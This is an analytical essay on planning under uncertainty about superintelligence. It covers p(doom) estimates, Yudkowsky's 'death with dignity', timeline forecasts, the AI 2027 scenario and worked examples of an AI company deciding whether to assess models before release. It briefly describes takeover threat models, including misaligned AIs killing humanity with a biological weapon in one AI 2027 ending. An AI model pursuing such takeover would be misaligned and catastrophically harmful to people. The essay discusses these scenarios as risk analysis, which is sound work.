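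Yudkowsky has long objected to invented probabilities. A comment on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes his 2008 advice that "numbers should come from numbers". Another participant in the discussion thinks it would be "crazy" to talk about the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, and finds estimates most useful when they are conditional on how hard alignment is and what precautions people take. Giving a conditional estimate seems the better policy for a book that has already stated its condition. Even a rough range, such as "above 95%", would give readers more information than "will".

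The bluntness was deliberate. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, also by Alexander, reports that MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested, evasive messages and might act on a clear one. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say some officials in Washington share their concerns but can't solve the problem unless many more join them. These are good reasons to talk openly about extinction, but they don't explain why a writer should leave out how sure she is.

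Yudkowsky and Soares aren't misrepresenting their own view, since they are so confident that saying "will" only slightly overstates it. The public is more likely to be misled later, when readers may forget the condition "if anyone builds it" and adopt a confidence that even Harms thinks they haven't earned.

Bentham's Bulldog also worries that readers will conclude that a ban is the only hope and that alignment research is futile. Harms answers that alignment research is his job. Even someone certain that the title is true could consistently hold his position. The foundation directors who were certain of catastrophe given B saw no value in research only because they assumed that developers would keep using methods like today's. Research that led to a quite different method would make the condition false, so it might save everyone even if the book is right.

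### Safety from ignorance

Some people who reject the book's confidence conclude that there is little to fear. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that extinction is only one distant possibility among many.

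Alexander asks what people would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everybody, doesn't make the risk 1%, since someone else could list two hundred and get 0.5%. A lack of proof doesn't make the risk zero either. Early in the covid pandemic, Alexander writes, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

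Alexander's rule for total uncertainty, that one should give a statement 50%, has the same problem as counting the aliens' motives. If nobody knows whether the ship carries missionaries, traders or an army, the rule gives each possibility 50%, for a total of 150%. Ignorance alone can't justify a probability of catastrophe, high or low. His 33% estimate for extinction from AI doesn't depend on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

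Cowen's better argument is that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which many things work together, so people who keep arguing about AI will tend to talk themselves into pessimism. If he is right, readers should discount a persuasive story of disaster, but that only moves their credence back towards where it started. The reader who went from 0.1 to 0.31 might decide that the book's case is only twice as likely to look this good if the title is true as if it is false. Her credence would then be about 0.18, still above 0.1.

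The title of Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, is as categorical as Yudkowsky and Soares's, and has no "if". The review argues that markets, societies and ecosystems are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict. This is an argument about the limits of AI, so it isn't simply the fallacy. But it is mainly a reason to doubt that an AI could steer civilisation precisely, and killing people may take much less control than steering them. The world would also be just as hard to predict for the people trying to stop the AI.

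Kraus writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways", and it shifts extreme estimates the most. Someone who puts the overall risk at 2.6%, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the 24% in the table is nearer the truth, would get about 4.7% by averaging the two with those weights. The same doubt would lower a 99.5% estimate to about 92%, raising the chance of survival that person should plan on from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 12.

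## Assuming a hypothesis because plans matter only if it is true

Someone who gives humanity a 1 in 12 chance of surviving superintelligence may still plan only for the case where it survives. Her work is wasted if everyone will die whatever she does, so she assumes they won't, even though she still thinks survival is unlikely.

People reason this way in ordinary emergencies. A sailor in a lifeboat has one flare left and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a ship is close enough to see it. The flare can't help her if no ship is near, so she acts as if one is near and fires it.

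### When the probability drops out

Let H be the hypothesis that a ship is near. The sailor's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Her choice between plans makes a difference only if H is true.
- Possibilities in which every plan leads to the same result should not affect her choice.
- Therefore, she should choose the plan that is best given H.

The second premise is true because a result that all the plans share adds the same amount to each plan's expected utility, so it can't change which plan is best. If the first premise is also true, the sailor should fire the flare whether the chance of a ship is one in ten or one in a thousand. She has accepted the hypothesis to choose a plan, and is no more confident of it than before.

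The first premise is often false. Perhaps ships pass this way at dawn, and a sailor who fires her only flare at night will have nothing to signal with in the morning. She then has to compare firing now with waiting, both if a ship is near and if it isn't. On average, firing now beats waiting by:

P(H) × gain if H + (1 − P(H)) × effect if not H

Suppose the probability of H, that a ship is near, is 0.1, and firing now is 10 units better than waiting if H is true. If firing makes no difference when H is false, its expected advantage over waiting is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = +1, so she should fire. If firing is 2 units worse than waiting when H is false, its expected advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so she should wait. In this second case, firing is the better plan only if the probability of a ship is above 1 in 6. The probability of H therefore matters once the plan does any harm when H is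 false.

A plan can also do some good when H is false. A researcher whose work will take decades might assume that she has time to finish it, because the work looks pointless if powerful AI is coming soon. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that she may not need this assumption, because future AI researchers could take up an unfinished research agenda. If the unfinished work is worth 0.5, the plan is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

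### Yudkowsky's objections

In the second question of his 2022 "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky imagines a questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky tells him not to act on that assumption. The post also warns some readers against calculating expected utilities at all.

His main objection is that the worlds where humanity survives aren't like that. He expects survivors to be people who kept facing how bad things were until something went unexpectedly well and they could use it. Some good surprise is much more likely than the specific one that a particular plan needs.

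Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, with 1 percentage point from the questioner's scheme and 9 from surprises that nobody can name yet. If he works only on the scheme, he gains 10 units of value if it succeeds, but loses 2 if a surprise makes survival possible, because he isn't ready to help. The expected value of working only on the scheme is therefore 0.01 × 10 − 0.09 × 2 = −0.08. He mistakenly treated "my scheme can work" as equivalent to "survival is possible". His efforts may well be useless unless survival is possible, but that is no reason to prefer his scheme to other work.

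Yudkowsky also objects that such assumptions pile up. Someone facing an unwelcome fact reasons that he is doomed if it is true, so he may as well assume it is false, and then does the same with the next one. If he makes five such assumptions, each with a probability of 0.5 given the ones before, he is planning for a world with a probability of about 3%. A plan that gains 10 only in that world has an expected gain of about 0.3, while a plan that gains 1 and needs just one of the assumptions has an expected gain of 0.5. Yudkowsky thinks an expected-utility argument could justify at most one such assumption, and that people who make them usually don't keep count.

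Finally, he thinks these schemes usually do harm. They take people and money from more realistic work, and their inventors dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He adds that a plan in this field that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has a 0% chance. He presumably means close to 0%, since he has also written that 0 is not a probability.

Yudkowsky argues that people put the wrong numbers into the formula by overestimating P(H) and entering 0 for the harm their plans do when H is false. This doesn't refute the formula itself. He is probably right about many clever schemes, but his objection is much weaker against a plan that uses few resources and has few side effects, such as firing a flare when there is a whole box of them.

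### Playing to your outs

*Death with dignity* struck some readers as a demoralising slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposes a replacement from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards could save her and play as if she will draw one, because trying to limit the damage will almost certainly lead to a slow loss.

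The advice is sound in Magic because the first premise of the sailor's argument holds there. Losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly, so a gamble does no harm in games the player would have lost anyway. If 2 of the 40 cards left in her deck would win the game, she has a 5% chance of drawing one next turn, and she can plan for that draw without expecting it.

Losing badly can be worse in real life, and people rarely know what their outs are. The reply to Yudkowsky therefore comes with safeguards:

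- Don't assume that one particular clever scheme will work.
- Find a real out before playing to it. Someone who has none should spend her time looking, for example by searching for new alignment strategies or recruiting talented researchers.
- Don't treat long odds as permission for crazy or violent plans, most of which wouldn't work anyway.

The reply also distinguishes a comfortable assumption from something that has to go right in any successful plan. If every route to survival needs governments to be able to detect secret AI projects, a researcher can reasonably work on detection even if she doubts that the rest of the plan will succeed. Her assumption excludes only futures that were lost anyway. If she instead assumed that her favourite alignment method works, she would also exclude futures in which someone else's method does.

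Commenters on the reply doubt that the safeguards are enough. One recommends imagining someone screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" until the lesson sinks in, since a person who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others without noticing. Another points out that things may turn out less bad than they look, in which case a desperate gamble could lose what ordinary careful play would have won. A further concern is that doing great damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh the benefit even if the slogan improves most people's plans.

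The author answers that reckless people tend to be bad at carrying out their plans, and that the bigger problem is that too few people are trying to make good plans. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if reckless people remain incompetent.

The author thinks the underlying strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky wants people to raise humanity's log odds of survival, and counts each doubling of the odds as one unit of "dignity". Going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 earns about one unit, as does going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2, although the second adds over 160 times as much probability. The scale is therefore a poor guide to how much good a project does. Its use is psychological, because someone who feels that every plan has a 0% chance may still be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified.

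People also disagree about what the outs (the remaining ways to succeed) are. *FAQ*, a 2026 essay about whether human genetic engineering could help before AI arrives, argues for working on ways to have more intelligent children, who might grow up to solve alignment. This would take decades, and the essay accepts that it would be almost useless if AGI (AI with general intelligence at least equal to ours) came within 15 years. But it argues that there are few outs if AGI comes in five years, so work that would help if it comes later deserves more attention.

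The essay supports this with a calculation. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived is about 13% after 40 years and 8% after 50. Bringing a solution forward from year 50 to year 40 would therefore cut the risk by about 5 percentage points, or by about 1 point if the yearly chance is 10%. Both figures assume that AGI is fatal if it comes before the solution, and that the solution works. The essay notes that the calculation leaves out ways in which greater human intelligence could increase the risk from AI.

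### Planning for an early arrival

"Timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world. People who plan for short timelines often expect to do more good if AI arrives early, even if they think it will probably arrive late. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is 0.2, and a month's work aimed at that case does 5 units of good if it happens. A month aimed at a late arrival does 1 unit if that happens. Assuming that each kind of work is useless in the other case, the comparison is:

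- work for an early arrival: 0.2 × 5 = 1
- work for a late arrival: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The first month should go to the early case, although AI is still four times as likely to arrive late.

Later months of work usually do less good than the first, because the most useful tasks usually get done first. Suppose the first month is worth 1 if spent on the early case and 0.8 if spent on the late one, and that in either case the second month does half as much good as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. A team with ten months should then spend six on the early case and four on the late one. If the team had adopted "AI will arrive early" as its default and spent all ten months on the early case, the tenth month would have added only 0.1, when spending that month on the late case would have added 0.8.

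In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early arrival and started betting on it. His example is a book that needs five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, but someone who assumed an early arrival would never write it.

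Forecasts of the date vary widely and can change quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its own in November 2026 after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI systems would probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. The table compares their forecast for a later milestone with other people's. It includes figures for the researcher Ryan Greenblatt from Multiplier, a blog on AI policy, and figures that Ord gives for Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo.

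| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
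| Ord | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. The November forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Kokotajlo, who helped write the November forecast, had used a model three months earlier that put the chance of such a large speed-up by that date below 4%. He may have been right to change his mind so much, but the size of the change is a reason to expect further changes.

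The forecasts matter to the argument because they determine how much good early work must do, compared with late work, to be the better choice. If the probability of an early arrival is 0.2, early work must do more than 4 times as much good as late work. At 0.35 the figure is about 1.9 times, and at 0.65 it is about 0.54 times. Someone who gives an early arrival a probability of 0.65 doesn't need to claim that her efforts count only in that case, since she already thinks it is more likely than not.

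Estimates of how much good people could do in each case, which forecasters call "leverage", are even less certain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes the usual reasons for focusing on an early arrival: fewer people would have time to work on the problem, and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. But if AI arrives later, those who care about the risk will have more money, colleagues and knowledge. The effective altruism community has grown by about 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

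The Forethought note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. Someone would then have to reduce takeover risk by up to 1.5 percentage points in the early case to do as much good as a 1-point reduction in the later one. The note suggests that experienced researchers could do this, but that people giving away large sums would do better to plan for later automation. It presents these conclusions as rough, which seems right given how many guesses go into them.

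Multiplier applies similar numbers to a student deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Greenblatt puts 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. Counting only the years to 2036, she would score 15 + 45 = 60 without the degree and 1.4 × 45 = 63 with it, so she should enrol.

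Multiplier then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because her work would do more good if the crucial decisions came early, and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. The early years now account for about 44% of the total. Her score is about 87 without the degree and 60 with it, so she should go straight to work. The author says the multipliers may be totally wrong, and the decision is very sensitive to them. Increasing the weight of the early years by just over 20%, instead of tripling it, would be enough to make skipping the degree the better choice.

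Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, shows that working where effort matters can lead optimists and pessimists in opposite directions. Suppose both think there is a 0.2 chance that AI arrives early. The optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 3% if it doesn't, so about 71% of the catastrophes she fears follow an early arrival, and she works on that case. The pessimist gives humanity a 1% chance of surviving an early arrival and a 10% chance of surviving a late one. About 98% of the survival she hopes for follows a late arrival, so she works on that instead. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

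Delaney leans towards planning for dates somewhat earlier than the median, around the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived, partly because it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. He adds that in theory people should weigh their impact across all the possible dates. A single planning date is a convenient working default, but it makes it easy to overlook cases in which a different plan would do more good.

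### *AI 2027* as a scenario

A detailed story can help people plan even if it is unlikely to happen exactly as described. In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, an AI company automates its research in 2027, and its systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent. A committee then considers whether to slow down. In one ending it decides not to, and in 2030 misaligned AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives.

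Many media outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction. At its launch, Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of it to make them more engaging, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he considered most likely and because changing it would have been a nuisance.

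The most likely year for an event can still be unlikely. In Kokotajlo's later forecast in the table, 2028 was the most likely year for the milestone, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then. Many later years were each less likely than 2028 but together much more likely.

Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to get the most important points right and filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give the AIs some goals, and he recalled putting the chance that they had chosen the right ones at perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story has a 25% chance of naming the right year and, independently, a 15% chance of naming the right goals, it has less than a 4% chance of getting both right.

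Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce the most likely story. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chose the more likely outcome each month would never include the event, although it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years.

The same method can make a story move too fast. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter notes that a chain of most likely next steps tends to end too early, because a step can run late by much more than it can run early. Suppose each of three steps has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. Adding up the most likely times gives three years, but the chance of finishing that soon is only 12.5%, and the median is six years. One of the scenario's authors replied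 that by "mode" they meant the most likely year for the milestone, so the criticism applies to the method more than to their forecast.

The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also wanted to assume success and see what it would involve. They tried to write a version in which humanity had enough time to solve alignment even if it proved hard, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic, so their good ending depends on several pieces of luck.

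Critics and supporters can point to the step in the story where they expect events to go differently. Someone who expects AI companies to guard their models well might reject the part where China steals one, then ask whether the committee would still feel pressure to race. This would be harder with a list of probabilities.

The published scenario stays the same while its authors' forecasts change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. If AIs surpass human researchers in 2027, that will support the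 scenario's dates, but it will be very little evidence that a biological weapon follows in 2030.

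## When to rely on a default and when to recompute

A default saves work by leaving out some possibilities, which does no harm if they wouldn't have changed the choice. A planner can often check this with a line of arithmetic. If the check fails, she can recompute by working out the probabilities and expected utilities for the specific case, but that takes time and she may get it wrong.

### Possibilities that are safe to ignore

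Suppose a planner's default favours option A over a rival option, and she thinks there is a probability e that the default is false. If the default is true, A is better than the rival by some amount, which is A's lead. If the default is false, the rival is better than A by some amount, which is the rival's gain. A is still the better choice on average if:

(1 − e) × lead > e × gain

Dividing both sides by 1 − e gives the condition for ignoring the possibility that the default is false:

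lead > e/(1 − e) × gain

If e = 0.04, the tennis fan's credence that her match was in Los Angeles, then e/(1 − e) is 1/24. If A's lead is 10 and the rival could gain at most 100, the lead only needs to exceed about 4.2, so the planner can ignore the 4% possibility. If the rival could gain 1,000, the lead would need to exceed about 42, so 10 is not enough. The planner could then ignore the possibility only if its probability were below about 1%.

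So no probability is small enough to ignore in every decision. The condition also allows a planner to rely on a default that is probably false. The electrician is right to treat every wire as live even if nine in ten are dead, because testing a wire takes her a few seconds and may save her life.

The test is strict because it uses the most that a rival could gain, so an option that fails it may still be the best. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) describes a shopper, David, who takes the nearest can of chickpeas. If that can has gone bad, another would have been much better. But David can't tell which cans are bad, so on average he would gain nothing by choosing another. In a similar example from Weatherson, someone may take one ten-dollar note from a pile. He can ignore the chance of forgery if the notes are all alike, but if one is a new plastic note that nobody has learned to forge, he should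 take that one. The paper notes are no more likely to be forgeries than before, but he now has a way to avoid the risk.

Small possibilities can also add up. Suppose a planner ignores ten possibilities, each with a probability of 0.01, only one of which can happen, and the same rival would beat A by 200 in any of them. Checked one at a time, each requires a lead of only about 2, so A's lead of 10 is enough. Together they have a probability of 0.1 and require a lead of about 22, so a planner who checks them only separately could choose A when the rival is better.

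People can also misjudge which possibility a default leaves out. The foundation directors in the opening example chose the campaign by assuming that superintelligence would be fatal even if they funded alignment research. They gave that a probability of 0.7, so they were ignoring a probability of 0.3, not the 0.1 suggested by their credence of 0.9 that superintelligence would be fatal. On their assumption, the campaign was better than the research by 6, but if the research was what saved humanity, it would be better than the campaign by 54. A lead of 6 is far below the 23 that the test requires.

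### The value of recomputing

The statistician I. J. Good used the name "Type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the cost of thinking. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, applies the idea to someone who can either act on a default or think first, a choice that some philosophers call "Hamlet's problem":

value of recomputing = expected improvement in the choice − cost of thinking

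Thinking is worthwhile if its net value is above zero. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises work by computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who identified two situations in which thinking isn't worthwhile: when the improvement is worth less than the time it takes, and when no possible result would change the choice.

The standard theory of probability leaves these costs out. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012) begins with a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize is $5. A guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so it is worth 50 cents. She should therefore compute the digit only if she can do it for less than $4.50.

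Whether David should check his groceries depends largely on how easy they are to check. He doesn't examine the chickpeas, but he opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Weatherson supposes that the eggs and the chickpeas cost the same, so David has as much to lose on either. Cracked eggs are more common than bad chickpeas, but Weatherson thinks David should look even if cracks became much rarer, because lifting a lid takes a second. With milk, David only reads the date, since he can't open the bottle and smell it.

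An AI company could reason in the same way about releases. Suppose its default is to treat every new model as dangerous and delay it while engineers add safeguards. These numbers are only for illustration:

- Delaying a model costs 1.
- Releasing a dangerous model without delay costs 50.
- One model in ten is dangerous.

Releasing every model immediately would lead to an average loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 per model, so the company does better to delay them all, even though nine in ten are harmless. Immediate release is better only for a model with less than a 1/50 (2%) chance of being dangerous.

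Now suppose the company can hire assessors for 0.2 per model, and they rate 30% of models "low risk". If 1% of the models with that rating are dangerous, releasing one costs 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 on average, which is 0.5 less than delaying it. The company saves this on only 30% of its models, so the assessment is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per model. That is less than the 0.2 it costs, so the company should keep delaying every model.

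If only 0.1% of the models rated low risk are dangerous, releasing one carries an expected loss of 0.05 and gives a net saving of 0.95. The assessment is then worth 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, so the company should pay for it. The company breaks even if about 1 in 150 of the models rated low risk is dangerous.

The company can rule out some assessments without knowing how accurate they are. Even if no dangerous model ever got a low-risk rating, clearing 30% of models would save at most 0.3 per model. An assessment that cleared every harmless model and no others would be worth 0.9, so the company can turn down an assessment priced at 2.

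### Errors that nobody notices

These calculations assume that the company knows how often models rated low-risk are dangerous. Suppose it believes the figure is 0.1%, but an unnoticed blind spot leads the assessors to rate another 2% of the dangerous models low-risk. The table shows the results for 10,000 models, 1,000 of them dangerous. Savings are relative to delaying every model.

| Case | Models cleared | Dangerous models cleared | Saved before fees | Fees | Net result |
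|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of low-risk models are dangerous | 3,000 | 30 | 1,500 | 2,000 | −500 |
| 0.1% are dangerous | 3,000 | 3 | 2,850 | 2,000 | +850 |
| 0.1% expected, with an unnoticed 2% miss rate | 3,020 | 23 | 1,870 | 2,000 | −130 |

Each of the 20 extra dangerous models costs the company 50 instead of 1, which adds 980 to its losses. The assessment's value falls from 0.285 per model to about 0.187, less than the fee. A miss rate of about 1.7% would be enough to cancel the benefit.

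The company would have trouble finding an error this small. If it tested the assessors on 20 models that it already knew to be dangerous, it would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misses. It would need about 150 such models for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, and an AI company is unlikely to have that many.

If the blind spot were worse, with a 7% miss rate, the company would lose about 0.06 per model compared with never assessing anything, even if the assessment were free. This seems to conflict with a principle that Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* calls Bayesian lore: nobody should turn down free information, because at worst it leaves them where they started. On this view, the information in any apparent exception wasn't really free. But the company loses here because it misunderstands the rating. If it knew about the 7%, it would work out that about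 2.4% of the models rated low risk are dangerous, which is above its limit of 2%, so it would go on delaying them and lose nothing.

### The optimiser's curse

The company delays a model by default and releases it only if assessors rate its risk as low. If they wrongly rate a harmless model as risky, the company delays it as it would have done anyway, but if they wrongly clear a dangerous one, the company releases it. The more freely people look for reasons to depart from a default, the more often they act on mistaken reasons to do so. For example, if the company asked five firms, each with an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and released any model that at least one firm cleared, it would release nearly 10% of its dangerous models.

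This is an example of a wider problem that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse. A person who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that she has overestimated, even if her estimates are right on average. Suppose an analyst is choosing among ten projects that are all worth 0. Her estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of her errors are smaller than 10. The highest of her ten estimates will be about 15 on average, so she will fund that project expecting about 15 and get 0.

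To correct for this, the analyst should move every estimate towards what such projects are usually worth, and move the least reliable estimates furthest. Suppose the true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, then by Bayes' theorem she should multiply each estimate by 5²/(5² + 10²), which is 0.2. An estimate of 15 becomes 3. If she already has a project she knows is worth 5, she should switch to another only if its original estimate is above 25.

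A planner who can't do this calculation could use a rougher rule and keep the default unless the alternative looks much better. The rule makes sense if she knows more about the default than about the alternatives. If she picked the default because it once had the highest of ten unreliable estimates, she has probably overestimated it too.

Defaults can also go out of date. If safer training methods reduced the share of dangerous models from 10% to 1%, the average loss from releasing a model at once would be only 0.5, and the company would lose 0.5 on every model it delayed. It loses about 0.1 per model to the assessors' blind spot, so it can lose more by refusing to recompute.

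### When simple rules predict better

A calculation that includes more factors can be less accurate even if the person doing it makes no mistakes. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to include a factor that changes the true answer by 1. If she leaves it out, every forecast is off by 1, so her squared error is 1. If she includes it, she has to estimate its effect from past cases. If the average squared error of that estimate is 40 divided by the number of cases, then with 10 cases it is 4, and she does better to leave the factor out. She should include it only once she has more than 40 cases.

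Simple rules sometimes predict more accurately than complex strategies that try to apply decision theory. Psychologists call this the "less is more" effect, and Icard describes it as one of the main findings of research by Gerd Gigerenzer and others on heuristics, the simple rules that people use for hard problems. One such rule, "take the best", compares two options on the most informative feature that separates them and ignores everything else. Icard also reports Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton's argument that people do decidedly worse when they attempt a supposedly optimal method than when they use their usual rules.

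Weatherson also cites research on people who always look for the best option and people who settle for one that is good enough. In a 2002 study, Barry Schwartz and colleagues found that the first group, the "maximisers", were less happy with their choices and their lives. Later research found that maximisers took jobs with higher salaries but enjoyed them less, and another study found a similar pattern in people's choice of friends.

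Weatherson is cautious about these results, and he seems right to be. Another group of researchers divided people differently and found no effect. Even if maximisers are less happy, it doesn't follow that any one of them would become happier by changing her habits. The higher salaries also suggest that careful searching found better jobs in at least one respect. The results are some evidence that searching has drawbacks beyond the time it takes, but they're a weak argument against calculating when other people's lives depend on the answer.

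The predictive studies are more relevant to AI. They give a forecaster with little data a reason to distrust a model with thirty guessed inputs, but they don't support any particular default. "Plan on catastrophe" and "plan on AI being a normal technology" are both simple rules, and no one has a record of how either performs when superintelligence arrives. Gigerenzer and his colleagues study which features of an environment make a simple rule work well, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over which of those features would be present.

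### Deciding whether to calculate

Working out whether to calculate is itself a calculation, so the regress that threatened Renzo's shortcuts arises here too. Staffel rules out using an expected-utility calculation to choose which errors to ignore. Her point also applies to the test at the start of this section if a planner runs it before every decision.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a boy picking berries, who doesn't draw curves to decide when to stop. Knight remarked that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". In 1996 John Conlisk, also an economist, set out the regress that follows. If the original problem is P, accounting for the effort of solving it gives a new problem, F(P), which also takes effort to solve. Accounting for that effort gives F(F(P)), and so on. Conlisk suggested that people can safely ignore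 the later problems because they are so convoluted. Weatherson objects that a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences, and that F(F(P)) may be harder than P.

Weatherson answers that a person only has to follow the best procedure for someone with her limits. She doesn't have to work out that it is the best. The boy acts rationally if he stops picking at about the right time, whatever he is thinking. Any theory of rationality needs some rules that people simply follow, because a person who had to consult another rule before following each one would never get to follow any.

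Weatherson adds that nobody makes the same objection about missing information. A person choosing dinner should do what is best given what she knows, and economists don't require her to first find out exactly how much she knows, then how much she knows about that, and so on. He borrows Conlisk's idea of Martian economists, who assume that everyone has all the facts but may be bad at working things out. They could dismiss ignorance with the same regress that economists on Earth use to dismiss the effort of thinking, and the argument would be no better.

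This answers the philosophical objection, but the AI company still doesn't know whether to hire the assessors. It knows only that hiring them is rational if that is in fact the best policy. Weatherson discusses a more practical suggestion from the economist Miles Kimball, that people occasionally think hard about a whole class of decisions and then apply the result. A shopper could spend one afternoon working out how carefully to check each kind of grocery. Weatherson thinks, correctly in the case of groceries, that there are better uses for an afternoon.

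Kimball's suggestion could be worth a lot to the company. Suppose it can develop its own assessment for 2 and then run it for 0.05 per model. Even if 1% of the models it rates low risk are dangerous, the assessment is worth 0.15 per model. The company therefore gains 0.1 per model and recovers the initial 2 after 20 models. Buying the same assessment at 0.2 per model would never have been worthwhile.

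Rough limits also help to end the regress. Suppose the company can't tell whether a low-risk rating from the outside assessors means a danger of 1% or 0.1%, and considers both equally likely. The assessment is then worth 0.2175 on average, slightly more than the fee of 0.2, so the company should buy it. If the company could first find out which figure was right, it would avoid a loss of 0.05 in half the cases. Finding out is therefore worth 0.025, and the company should spend no more than that on it, an eighth of the assessment's fee. Working out how best to find out would be worth even less. The costs may not fall along with the benefits, but the company can stop as soon as the next question would clearly cost more than it could be worth.

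Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, look for the best way to divide a system's computer time between planning how to solve a problem and solving it. Time the system spends on planning is no longer available for solving the problem.

Thorstad (2022) connects the regress with another paradox, that a sensible rule of thumb can lead a person to act irrationally. It helps to judge the thinking and the action separately. If the company declines a worthless assessment and delays a model that turns out to be harmless, the delay was a waste, but the company still decided well.

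### When the deadline is uncertain

How much to calculate also depends on how soon someone will need the answer. Icard describes a study by Russell and Devika Subramanian of a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten zip codes. It has several neural networks, and the more accurate ones can take longer. If the next parcel arrives before the machine has sorted the last one, the machine jams.

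If the machine has a fixed amount of time for each parcel, it should run the most accurate network that can finish. If the next parcel could arrive at any moment, it can be better to run several faster networks in order of increasing accuracy. The machine then has a rough answer almost at once, and a better one if there is time.

A government that doesn't know when it will have to decide about superintelligence is in a similar position. If it commissions only a five-year study and has to decide in year two, it will have nothing to base the decision on. It would do better to agree on a default now, get a rough estimate in a month, and then pay for the longer study. The default is useful even if everyone expects the study to replace it.

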